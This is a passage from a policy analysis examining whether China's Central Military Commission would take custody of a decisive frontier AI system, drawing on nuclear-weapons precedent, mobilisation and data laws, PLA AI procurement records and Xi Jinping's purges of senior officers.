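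The CMC has the strongest hold on technologies that are finished weapons or whose development the military directed from early on. It has a weaker hold on semiconductors, even though China's armed forces could hardly fight without them, so importance alone does not explain the pattern. Frontier AI today looks much more like the technologies in the bottom three rows of the table than those in the top four, because it has civilian regulators and customers, and companies possess and operate it.

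The table covers only a few cases, and two of them, the bomb and its successor weapons, are the same technology at different times. The decisions were also made by Mao, Deng and Xi, who governed very different states. The pattern gives reason to doubt that a decisive AI system would automatically go to the military, but it can't show what Xi would do with one.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

A nuclear warhead can serve its main purpose, deterring an attack, while stored in a mountain for years, so China loses relatively little by keeping warheads separate from missiles. Some AI systems might work the same way. If a model's only decisive ability were to shut down an enemy's networks, the CMC could keep the model's weights on disconnected drives and load them onto computers only in a crisis. It would still have to update the model as the enemy changed its defences, but could do so occasionally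 and under guard.

A model that gave China a decisive lead in research would be useless in storage, because it would have to run all day, taking instructions from many scientists and sending them results. Missile submarines pose a milder version of this problem. They deter best when they are at sea with warheads on board, so the navy cannot easily copy the missile force's practice of storing warheads apart from missiles. Some American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that Chinese submarines already carry warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed it. Cunningham suggests that unreliable contact with submarines may lead China's leaders to consider giving crews advance authority to fire. The operators of a research model would need far more everyday discretion than those crews would.

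Custody of a bomb also depends on physical scarcity. A country needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium for each warhead, and a warhead that leaves the depot is missing from the next count. Anyone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a guard could count the drives every morning and find none missing. The CMC's experience with warheads would help it protect the building but would not solve the problem of undetected copying.

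The largest difference is who builds the technology. In the early 1960s the state owned the Lanzhou plant, employed the physicists and controlled the factories that supplied them. Chen writes that the main atomic research institute sent 914 scientific and technical staff to other parts of the programme between 1959 and mid-1965. The state could also let work on medicine or power stations stop, because no private investor was waiting for the income. A Chinese AI developer has shareholders and customers whose money helps pay for its next model. If officials stopped the civilian work to concentrate on a weapon, they would have to replace that money and persuade the engineers to stay.

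The leadership also had nine years between deciding to build the bomb and having one, which gave it time to create a ministry and decide who would do what. But a company might develop a decisive AI system while trying to improve a product. Officials would have to assign the five powers after the system existed, perhaps in a few weeks.

Supporters of the comparison with the bomb can argue that it fits a future decisive system better than it fits today's models. A company would probably keep a decisive model secret, and very few people would understand how it worked. If the model also needed a very large data centre to run at full strength, chips would be as necessary as enriched uranium was in 1964, because a thief who copied the weights could do little without the chips.

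This is a strong answer to the objection that AI is too widespread for anyone to hold. It is less persuasive about who would hold the most powerful AI, because a secret, scarce system would be easier for the CMC to guard but also easier for a company or a Party commission to keep to itself.

If Xi nevertheless followed the example of the 1960s closely, he would start with a commission of senior leaders that included both ministers and generals. The commission would leave the developers in their own organisation and give them whatever they needed. The CMC would receive a working AI system once it had a unit able to operate it, and Xi alone would decide whether to use it. He could take most of these steps today. But Zhou's commission could direct the bomb's builders because they worked for the state, and the engineers who train China's best AI models do not.

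## Whether the military could take over civilian AI

The PLA already uses models that civilian companies trained. It can download published weights or hire a contractor to install them. To take an unpublished model from an unwilling company, it would need help, because the armed forces generally have to ask civilian governments to requisition property for them. With Xi's support, the CMC could probably get a copy of the weights within days. Updating the model would be harder, because the PLA would depend on engineers who work for the company.

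### What the law allows

Article 51 of the National Defence Law, last revised in 2020, gives the state a general power to expropriate property, which means taking ownership of it, or to requisition it, which means using it temporarily. Governments at county level or above must compensate owners for their direct losses, according to the official English version, China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020).

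The National Defence Mobilisation Law sets out who does this and when. Legislators adopted its first revision since 2010 on 28 August 2026, and Presidential Order No. 83 brought it into force on 1 October. According to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), the state can mobilise in response to threats to its sovereignty, unity, territory, security or "development interests", so it does not have to be at war. Thorne told a US congressional commission in *China's National Defense Mobilization System* (2024) that the system is also used in emergencies other than war.

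The final law has 82 articles, two more than the draft that legislators published in April, and the later provisions seem to be numbered two higher. The draft's Article 58, for example, became Article 60. The table uses the draft's numbers for this law and adds two laws that also apply in peacetime.

| Provision | Who acts | What they can do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation Law, Articles 12–13 | The State Council and the CMC propose, the legislature's standing committee decides, and the president issues the order | Mobilise all or part of the country | Under a threat to the interests listed above |
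| Mobilisation Law, Article 13 | The State Council and the CMC together | Take necessary measures and report to the standing committee | Under a direct threat that needs an immediate response |
| Mobilisation Law, Articles 61–62 | Governments at county level or above, at a military unit's request | Requisition civilian property | After mobilisation, if reserves can't meet the need in time |
| Mobilisation Law, Article 59 | The same governments, with officers commanding teams that support combat | Call on organisations and citizens for defence service | After mobilisation |
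| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Police and state security agencies | Obtain data from organisations and individuals | To protect national security or investigate crimes |
| National Intelligence Law, Articles 14 and 17 | Intelligence agencies, including the PLA's | Ask for assistance and requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings | For intelligence work |

The mobilisation law does not let the CMC act alone against a company. JURIST's *China amended national defense law takes effect* (2021) reported that the 2020 revision of the National Defence Law gave the CMC overall responsibility for defence activities, a role it had shared with the State Council. This overstates the change for companies, because the State Council still directs defence research and production and shares every decision to mobilise. Xi could get both bodies to agree, and he would sign the mobilisation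 order himself as president. The law would not stop him, but it would require him to work through civilian officials.

It is also doubtful whether the power of requisition covers a model's weights. The draft defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials, without mentioning software or data. Article 47 does mention them, but it only requires companies that supply technology, data or software for military research and production to give that work priority once the state mobilises. A company could do so without giving up its model. However, a city government could requisition the servers with the weights still on them. It would have to return the servers after use, but returning them would help the company little if the PLA kept a copy of the weights.

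The 2010 law provided only for requisition of private property, and the revision adds expropriation. The National Defence Law already provided for both, so the state had this power before the revision, although Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* describes the change as an increase in the state's power to seize private property.

Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) argues that Article 7 of the final law, on data, leaves no meaningful legal barrier between Chinese companies' data and the military, and that Article 8 explicitly covers AI. In the April draft, Article 7 was one sentence that required the state to set up a data service system for mobilisation, without specifying who could take which data. The passage on technology that China Daily quotes refers to "advanced technologies" and "emerging fields" but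 does not name AI. Datenna sells checks on Chinese business partners, so it has a commercial interest in alarming readers.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* offers a more cautious reading, describing the technology provisions as a way to make civilian infrastructure reliable enough for military operations. On this reading, the PLA would prepare to use companies' systems, but the companies would still own them.

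Mobilisation would be a poor way to take over a secret project. It requires a formal decision by the legislature's standing committee and an order from the president, and foreign governments would treat either as a sign of coming war.

The PLA's legal powers over companies in peacetime are narrower. Under Article 54 of the Data Security Law, the CMC writes the rules for protecting military data, so a model that a PLA unit had trained on its own records would probably be under military rules from the start. The article gives the CMC no claim to a company's data. Military intelligence officers have the strongest peacetime power, since they can ask any organisation for "necessary" support. They might use this power to demand a demonstration of a hacking model, or even a copy of it, but it would be a weak legal basis for running a company's research for years.

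### The civilian bodies in between

The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence, the agency inside MIIT that supervises the arms industry, licenses companies to develop and make the weapons on an official list. The State Council and the CMC jointly issued the regulations for these licences in 2008. The CMC's Equipment Development Department separately checks companies that want to supply the PLA with equipment. A developer that adapted its model to guide missiles would probably need approval from both bodies, while one that sold a translation tool for office computers might not need a weapons licence.

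MIIT, a civilian ministry, also oversees seven universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence". All seven won AI contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024, and McFaul and colleagues count 114 contracts in total. Northwestern Polytechnical University won 33 of these, and it bought two H200 chips in October 2026. The ministry therefore has more experience arranging AI work for the military than preventing it.

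The Party commission on military-civil fusion could in principle settle disputes between the civilian and military sides. The Politburo created it in January 2017 with Xi as chairman, but its present status is unclear. McFaul and colleagues write that Chinese officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in recent years, at least in public, while keeping the same goals. They do not know why, though American sanctions on companies associated with the policy may be one reason. In a 2025 report, Cheung still expected the commission to help manage the military side of national strategic integration, which suggests it had not been abolished by then.

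Mobilisation offices would do much of the practical work of a takeover. Under Article 16 of the draft law, a national commission coordinates mobilisation, and its member bodies carry out its decisions. Each province, city and county has a similar commission under the local Party committee, with an office that handles daily business.

These local offices have become more civilian. From late 2022, local governments opened new mobilisation offices, many of which grew out of civil air-defence offices. The new offices took over work that the PLA's local commands had mostly done. Shanghai's office is part of the city government. Its leaders held a study session on digital technology in December 2025, after a lecture by the head of the city's data bureau, according to a January 2026 bulletin from Shanghai's civil defence education centre.

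It is less certain that the offices moved into the NDRC's own system. The draft law does not specify which ministry houses the national office, and the local offices answer to local leaders. The NDRC has a clearer role in preparing for mobilisation. Under Article 27, it and CMC departments draw up a list of construction projects and products that must meet military requirements. If a data centre were on this list, officials would have to consult the military on its design before approving it. The PLA could then plan years in advance to use the data centre, while a company paid for it and ran it.

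The offices also collect statistics on "mobilisation potential", which Article 25 requires government departments to give them. Companies that refuse to provide figures or falsify them risk a fine. Officials could learn from such statistics how many AI chips a company has and where they are, but little about what its best model can do.

### What the PLA buys

Procurement records are better evidence than the law of how the PLA gets AI in peacetime. For a CSET study, McFaul and colleagues collected contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to identify 2,857 about AI, and checked some of the results by hand. Their definition of AI is broad, so the contracts cover drones, robots and virtual reality as well as language models.

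In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The study looks closely at the 338 that won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of these (243) were companies that reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions.

Private companies received a smaller share of the money than the figures suggest. State-owned companies won contracts worth $242.9 million, and private ones $100.8 million. The average contract was worth about $747,000 for a state-owned company and $170,000 for a private one. Eleven of the 15 suppliers with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with links to the defence sector. The classification also counts companies as private too readily, because it relies on their descriptions of themselves. McFaul and colleagues think many of the private suppliers almost certainly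 have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

The most successful private supplier was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts. Its former parent, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, sold its shares in 2021, but iFlytek executives remained among the ultimate owners. iFlytek Digital's work for the PLA included a system to process and translate speech and another to support decisions. The next most successful suppliers included PIESAT, which works with satellite data, and the drone maker JOUAV. None of these three companies trains any of China's leading general-purpose models.

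The contracts are also far too small to pay for a frontier model. The 2,090 notices that listed a price total $535.5 million over two years, about 6% of what Epoch AI estimates the commercial campus in Ulanqab cost to build. The study excludes secret contracts, which could be much larger. But in its public contracts, the PLA mostly buys AI for particular jobs, from many suppliers.

### DeepSeek models on military computers

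Since DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, much of this business has been installing DeepSeek's models and connecting them to military systems. In *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), the policy analyst Charles Sun cites a Jamestown Foundation analysis of hundreds of tenders for DeepSeek work, which found that private companies had won most of the contracts. Sun also applies CSET's three-quarters figure to all winners of AI contracts, although it covers only those that won two or more.

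Sun's main example is Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company with 266 employees in the coal-mining province of Shanxi. It has clearance for classified projects, builds mostly on Huawei chips, and has won some of the PLA's largest contracts to install DeepSeek models. Sun argues that because anyone can download the models for free, the companies that install them compete on how quickly they can adapt them to a customer's needs, which small private firms are good at.

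The PLA's AI suppliers are not always honest. On 8 February 2026 the Cyberspace Force's procurement department announced that 100 Trust, one of the main suppliers, had submitted false documents in a bid, and barred it from all military contracts for a year. The company had deceived its buyers at least for a time. Sun concludes that the number of contracts is a poor guide to what the PLA can do with AI.

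Reports of the installed models' performance also need careful reading. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and estimated that human planners would need 48 hours. This comparison measures only speed, not whether the assessments were right.

In these cases the PLA has its own copy of the model and decides how to use it without DeepSeek's permission. But a model that foreign armed forces can also download gives the PLA no exclusive advantage.

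The CMC can also look for unpublished technology. Its Science and Technology Commission runs rapid response groups in Shenzhen and other cities, which resemble the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, an office that seeks out commercial products for the American armed forces. An officer in one of these groups might hear about a new model from its developers before the CAC did, and could introduce the company to a military customer. To get the model's weights, the officer would still need the company's agreement or an order from someone more powerful.

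### A hypothetical takeover, step by step

A hypothetical private company in Shenzhen has an unpublished model that can break into military networks. Its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, as much as Kimi K3's. The company rents computers in Ulanqab, and 300 employees keep the model working. Its managers would rather sell access than give the model away. During a crisis at sea, Xi decides that the CMC should run the model. Under the draft mobilisation law, the takeover might go as follows.

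1. The rapid response group in Shenzhen or the Ministry of State Security tells the leadership what the model can do.
2. The State Council and the CMC propose a partial mobilisation, the legislature's standing committee approves it, and Xi issues the order. If there is no time for this, the State Council and the CMC act first and report to the committee.
3. The Cyberspace Force asks for the servers that hold the weights, and Shenzhen's city government requisitions them. Over a ten-gigabit connection, soldiers could copy the weights in about 40 minutes.
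4. Ulanqab's government requisitions space in the data centre, and the NDRC looks for computers elsewhere for the customers who have to leave. The State Council and the CMC can jointly impose controls on electricity and information networks.
5. Shenzhen's government calls up the engineers for defence service. Officers can command those who support combat, while the company continues to pay their wages.
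6. The CMC chooses the targets, and the Cyberspace Force gives the model its instructions.

After the sixth step, the CMC would have a copy of the model, decide how to use it, and operate it with the company's staff. Civilian governments would have carried out the third, fourth and fifth steps, though none would have had much choice.

The fifth step would probably cause the most trouble. Article 58 lists the kinds of organisation that must provide defence service, including telecommunications and cybersecurity companies, but does not name AI developers. The city could call up the engineers as individuals instead, but Article 59 puts only teams that support combat under military command. Engineers who stayed in Shenzhen to improve the model would more likely be doing military research under contract, with their usual managers in charge. Officers could order them to work but would struggle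 to tell whether they were doing their best.

In peacetime Xi could more simply have a senior official tell the company's founder to sign a contract with the Cyberspace Force. The company would install a copy of its model on military servers, lend some engineers and receive a large fee. Neither the legislature nor the mobilisation offices would have to know, and foreign governments would see nothing unusual. The founder could hardly refuse, given what happened to Ant Group. The PLA would get nearly everything it got in the first version, and the company's engineers would have more reason to cooperate.

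### Whether the CMC would need to own the company

A government can take control of a company without sending in soldiers or changing who owns it. In 2023 Russia put the local subsidiaries of Danone and Carlsberg under "temporary management", as Kwiatkowski recounts in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*. New managers can learn to make yoghurt and beer from existing staff and written recipes. A frontier AI developer depends far more on a few experts, who could leave or lose interest under new management.

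PLA ownership would also hurt a developer's business. The United States put iFlytek on its list of companies subject to export restrictions in 2019, and a developer that belonged openly to the PLA would expect the same treatment. It could lose foreign customers and American chips, leaving it with less money and computing power for its next model. By buying through small contractors, the PLA uses commercial models while exposing their developers to less of this risk.

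The procurement records show that the PLA commonly buys AI from civilian suppliers in this way. They cannot show whether it has ever seized a model, because a seizure would not produce a contract notice. They also cover products that suppliers wanted to sell, but a company with a decisive system might have more to lose from sharing it.

If the CMC already had a working copy of a finished system, it would gain little by owning the company. If the system were still improving, the CMC would need the developers to keep working, and owning the shares would not guarantee that.

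The military would have a stronger reason to go beyond a contract if it wanted exclusive control of a model. If it only had a copy on its own servers, the company would still have the original and could sell access to others, publish the weights or lose them to a foreign spy. The CMC could post guards at the company, but its own powers would not let it block an export, cancel a public release or stop an engineer from leaving the country. It would depend on the commerce ministry, the CAC and the police to do those things.

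## Whether the leader would trust the Central Military Commission with it

Xi could order civilian bodies to help the CMC take over a company's model. Whether he would depends partly on how much he trusts the officers who would receive it, and he has removed most of the senior ones since 2023. He might therefore keep a decisive AI system away from the military. But the purge has also tightened his personal control over the armed forces, which could make them a safer place for it.

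### Who is left on the commission

The CMC had seven members after the Party congress of October 2022. According to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026), Li Shangfu, the defence minister, fell from power in October 2023; Miao Hua, who ran political work, in November 2024; and He Weidong, one of the two vice chairmen, in October 2025. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the other vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. That left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had spent his career investigating other officers and had become a vice chairman three months earlier.

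The formal steps against the two generals took most of the year. The legislature removed them from the state commission in late August, according to The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026). The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) reported on 21 September that the Party had expelled both men. The Central Committee confirmed the expulsions at its plenum on 29 October but announced nobody for the five empty seats, according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026). The commission still had two members on 4 November.

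In July Xi promoted two officers to full general: Wang Gang, the air force commander, and Zhang Shuguang, who also took over the CMC's anti-corruption work. NPR's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) suggests the promotions could put them in line for seats on the commission. James Char, a security scholar in Singapore, does not expect Xi to fill the commission before the Party congress in late 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

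*The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals below the commission whom the authorities had officially purged since 2022. It lists another 65 as possibly purged, mostly because they missed meetings they should have attended. Some of the 65 may be innocent or ill, and one theatre commander disappeared and then came back. In February 2026, only 11 of 52 key posts had a permanent holder, and acting officers filled another 23.

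### Officers who would handle an AI programme

The purge has hit the officials who buy weapons especially hard. Zhang Youxia oversaw procurement from 2012 to 2017, and Li Shangfu was once his deputy. In May 2026 a military court gave Li and another former defence minister suspended death sentences for bribery, Deccan Herald reports. Officials awarding frontier AI contracts would face the same temptation to take bribes.

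The October plenum also expelled Zhao Xiaozhe, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *刘建超、钟绍军等33人被开除党籍 李云泽被撤销党内职务*. The official list gives only names, but Zhao was probably the head of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, whose rapid response groups look for commercial AI. The same list included two former directors of the CMC's General Office, which manages the commission's paperwork and access to its chairman. One of them, Zhong Shaojun, had been Xi's secretary since 2002.

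Lei Fanpei, another of those expelled, was second in command of the office of the Party commission on military-civil fusion, according to The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens*. The article relies on *The Epoch Times*, a newspaper hostile to the Party, so his post needs better confirmation. If he did hold that post, Xi has removed senior people from each of the main channels through which the CMC would acquire a company's model.

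The forces most likely to use such a model have been purged less. Lin and colleagues found no purge among the leaders of the Cyberspace Force by February 2026. The Aerospace Force and the Information Support Force had kept their commanders, although the latter had probably lost its political commissar, the officer responsible for loyalty. This may reflect greater trust, but it may also reflect timing, because all three forces were less than two years old and investigations of senior officers can take up to a year.

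### How *PLA Daily* describes commanders and machines

Jaehwan Lim, writing in the American online magazine War on the Rocks, studied what the armed forces publish about AI and command. He collected more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026, selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control, and searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords. He counted an article as asserting the human commander's authority if it explicitly gave a person, rather than a machine, the final decision or the responsibility for it.

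The number of such articles rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. They typically describe AI as an assistant that sorts information and drafts options. The usual justification is the professional argument that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war.

Much of the increase reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, and those linking AI to command roughly tripled. The share of all articles mentioning AI that assert the commander's authority, already an established position, rose only from about 5% to about 6%.

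Lim acknowledges the limits of these counts. Keyword searches measure how often a newspaper frames a subject in a certain way, and nobody categorised the articles by hand. The articles also state an authorised position, not what officers privately believe, and *PLA Daily*'s editors could hardly publish one saying that Xi doubts his generals. The study therefore shows that the PLA has no declared intention of letting machines make the final decision, but it can't measure Xi's trust.

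### Whether the commission has become ceremonial

The PLA insists in its newspaper that experienced commanders are irreplaceable while Xi is removing them, which Lim sees as a contradiction. Lim argues that Xi is willing to tolerate an emptied commission, because a single plenum could have refilled it. In Lim's view, either Xi accepts some damage to the army's readiness in exchange for political reliability, or he regards the commission as increasingly ceremonial now that the chairman responsibility system lets him direct operations through his personal staff.

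If the commission is only temporarily weak, Xi could refill it and later give it the system. If it is ceremonial, "the CMC" would mean Xi, a few military aides and the departments below them. Giving the CMC the system would then be close to Xi holding it himself, though soldiers rather than civilians would guard the computers.

Xi had another chance to fill the vacancies at the October plenum and didn't take it, which supports the claim that he tolerates them. His reasons are less clear. Asia Society suggests that he may be waiting for the 2027 congress so that he can vet candidates more thoroughly, after earlier promotions went badly. If so, the vacancies don't necessarily mean that he thinks the commission is useless.

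The fall of Zhong Shaojun and Fang Yongxiang also casts some doubt on the idea that Xi runs the army through trusted staff. Both had been director of the General Office, the military post closest to him. Xi may have found replacements he trusts more, but little is public about who they are.

The departments under the commission still function. Lin and colleagues found that routine operations continued, while large exercises suffered. In 2024, the PLA began exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of events that Beijing considered provocative. In April 2025, after the purge had reached the command responsible for Taiwan, the PLA took 19 days to begin. Taking over a frontier AI developer would be at least as unfamiliar to officers in acting posts as a large joint exercise, and they might hesitate to make decisions that a permanent commander could later reverse.

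### Why Xi might withhold the system

A general whose engineers could disable foreign command networks might also be able to disable Beijing's. No analyst appears to have publicly argued that Xi would deny the military a decisive AI system for this reason, but the argument follows fairly directly from the charges against his generals.

Those charges concern political loyalty as well as bribery. *PLA Daily* accused Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli of having "gravely trampled upon" the chairman's authority over the CMC. At a legislative meeting in 2026, Xi told the remaining officers that the military must never contain anyone with a "divided heart" towards the Party, according to Deccan Herald. A leader who believed his commanders were disloyal would be reluctant to give them a weapon that they could copy and he did not understand.

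He would also have reason to doubt their reports. In a 2014 speech to senior officers, Xi complained of training exercises so fake that soldiers carried shovels and sticks instead of guns. An officer who could stage an exercise for inspectors could also choose easy tests for an AI model. Rob Pierce, whose work Lim discusses, predicts that the purges will make this worse, because officers afraid of visible failure will script exercises and exaggerate their readiness.

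The Rocket Force is the most relevant precedent because it already has custody of a decisive technology, nuclear missiles. Xi has purged it more heavily than any other service, and all four of its past commanders have been purged. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to corrupt procurement, but think its control of the missiles also brought extra scrutiny. Officers who received a decisive AI system could expect the same treatment.

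Yet Xi replaced generals in the Rocket Force but left it in charge of the missiles, which suggests that distrust of particular generals does not lead him to take weapons away from the military. The comparison with AI is limited, because no civilian organisation could readily take over hundreds of missile launchers, whereas civilians already possess and operate China's best AI models. The CMC would therefore get one only if Xi decided to hand it over.

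### Why he might consider a purged army safer

The purge could also give Xi a reason to trust the commission, because no general now has the seniority, combat record and personal following that Zhang Youxia had. Char expects Xi to keep decisive control over military affairs, in part because the protégés of Zhang and Miao Hua have also fallen. New commanders would owe their posts to Xi and know what happened to their predecessors. By contrast, a minister or a company founder might have other sources of support, such as provincial allies or private investors.

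Xi does seem to trust at least one officer, Zhang Shengmin. Zhang's election in October made him the first person to join the Politburo outside a Party congress since 1994, Neil Thomas told Mint. He has spent his career looking for officers who hide things, which would help him watch the people in charge of an AI system but would help less with judging whether an engineer had altered the model.

Official statements present the army as safer after the expulsions. The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026) reports *PLA Daily*'s claim that removing the two men would promote the military's "purity and honour". In Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the Central Committee likewise declared that it had removed "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state,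 and the military". These statements are poor evidence of Xi's private view, because no official could say publicly that the purge had failed.

Xi's own record in choosing officers is stronger evidence, and it suggests the opposite. In 2016 he told an internal audience that he should handle senior military appointments personally. Lin and colleagues count 35 officers he promoted to the highest rank since 2020. By February 2026, 32 of them had apparently come under investigation, and 29 had been purged or possibly purged. Xi has also declared success too early before. In 2018 he told the CMC that his reforms had "saved the military", but five years later he began removing the commanders those reforms had produced.

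Custody of an AI system would last for years, so Xi would need to keep trusting the new commanders long after he appointed them. If he turned against one of them, he could replace that general in a day, but he would also have to find out whether anyone loyal to the general had a copy of the weights.

### Replacing officers with AI

Lim sees the purges as a sign that Xi distrusts his human commanders, and the PLA's interest in AI as a sign of hope that machines can compensate for them. If he is right, Xi is calling for an intelligent military partly because of his trouble with personnel. A capable model could draft a campaign plan while the Joint Staff Department has no permanent chief. It could also compare a unit's readiness report with its fuel use and maintenance records, and flag an officer who seemed to be lying.

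Xi's distrust of the armed forces would give him a reason to put AI into them. But he would still need honest people to supply the model's data. If a regiment falsified its fuel records to match a false readiness report, the model might not detect it. He would also have to trust the technicians who set the model's instructions, and he would find them harder to judge than a general whose father had fought beside his own.

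Most of these tasks would not need a decisive system either. Published models that the PLA already installs could check many kinds of records. Lim's argument therefore better explains why Xi would want more AI in the military than why he would give the CMC China's most powerful system. If a stronger model could reduce his need for generals, he might prefer to keep it in the Party's General Office and send the PLA only orders.

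*PLA Daily*'s articles don't support the idea that the leadership has chosen to replace commanders with AI. Their insistence on human responsibility could be meant to reassure officers who fear replacement, but it could just as well describe the actual policy.

### Purges in the civilian organs

Xi has purged civilian officials too. The October plenum punished 34 members and alternates of the Central Committee, 18 of them in civilian cases and 16 in military ones. The 33 expulsions were the most any plenum had confirmed since 1978, according to HK01's *五中全會｜開除33名高層黨籍 含馬興瑞張又俠 改革開放後最多*. Officers hold only about a fifth of the committee's seats, so they were punished at several times the rate of civilians.

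Several of the civilian cases also have military connections, including former heads of companies that build missiles, warships and nuclear facilities, according to The Tribune. Of the main agencies that deal with AI, only MIIT had a former head on the list, Jin Zhuanglong. The plenum did not punish the heads of the CAC, the NDRC or MOST. This comparison covers only members and alternates of the Central Committee, so it would miss a punished deputy minister or testing laboratory director.

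The civilian agencies have also recovered faster. Jin lost his post as MIIT's Party secretary in February 2025, and Li Lecheng took over that month. Li Shangfu's seat on the CMC has been empty since October 2023. A civilian agency could probably keep supervising an AI developer after losing its minister, while a two-member CMC would have fewer people with the authority to settle disputes.

Xi's trust in civilian officials has limits. Business Today's *China's Communist Party expels 33 senior officials as Xi Jinping tightens grip* reports that by October 2026 the Party had punished two former heads of financial regulators as well as Jin. Asia Society concluded in January that nobody in the elite was safe. But a disloyal minister has no troops, so Xi could let a minister supervise a system while trusting him less than he would need to trust a general. The fall of Xi's former secretary, Zhong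 Shaojun, also raises doubts about the Party-centre view, because Xi would not necessarily keep trusting a small group of personal aides.

### What would show which way Xi is leaning

Several developments would help to distinguish between the two arguments about trust.

| Development | What it would suggest | Latest public position |
|---|---|---|
| Xi appoints officers with experience of technical projects to the CMC | He is preparing it for a larger role in AI | Five seats empty on 4 November 2026 |
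| The CMC creates an organ to run frontier AI | He would trust the military to operate it | No such organ announced |
| Developers must report powerful models to a Party body and not to the PLA | He wants to keep the military away from them | No such rule known |
| Xi gives another body custody of nuclear warheads | He no longer trusts the military with decisive weapons | No transfer reported |
| Investigators remove the Cyberspace Force's leaders | He distrusts the unit best placed to use a hacking model | None removed by February 2026 |
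| *PLA Daily* stops insisting that commanders decide | He is willing to replace officers' judgement with AI | 153 articles took the established line in 2025 |

The new commission of 2027 would be the most useful of these signs, because Xi will have had years to choose its members. But a company might produce a decisive system before then. If Xi needed it to attack foreign networks, he would probably have to involve the Cyberspace Force, even if he distrusted the high command. He could limit the risk by giving that force a copy for one operation and leaving the original with the company. If the system's main use was research, he would have no comparable need to involve the military, so his distrust of it would matter more.
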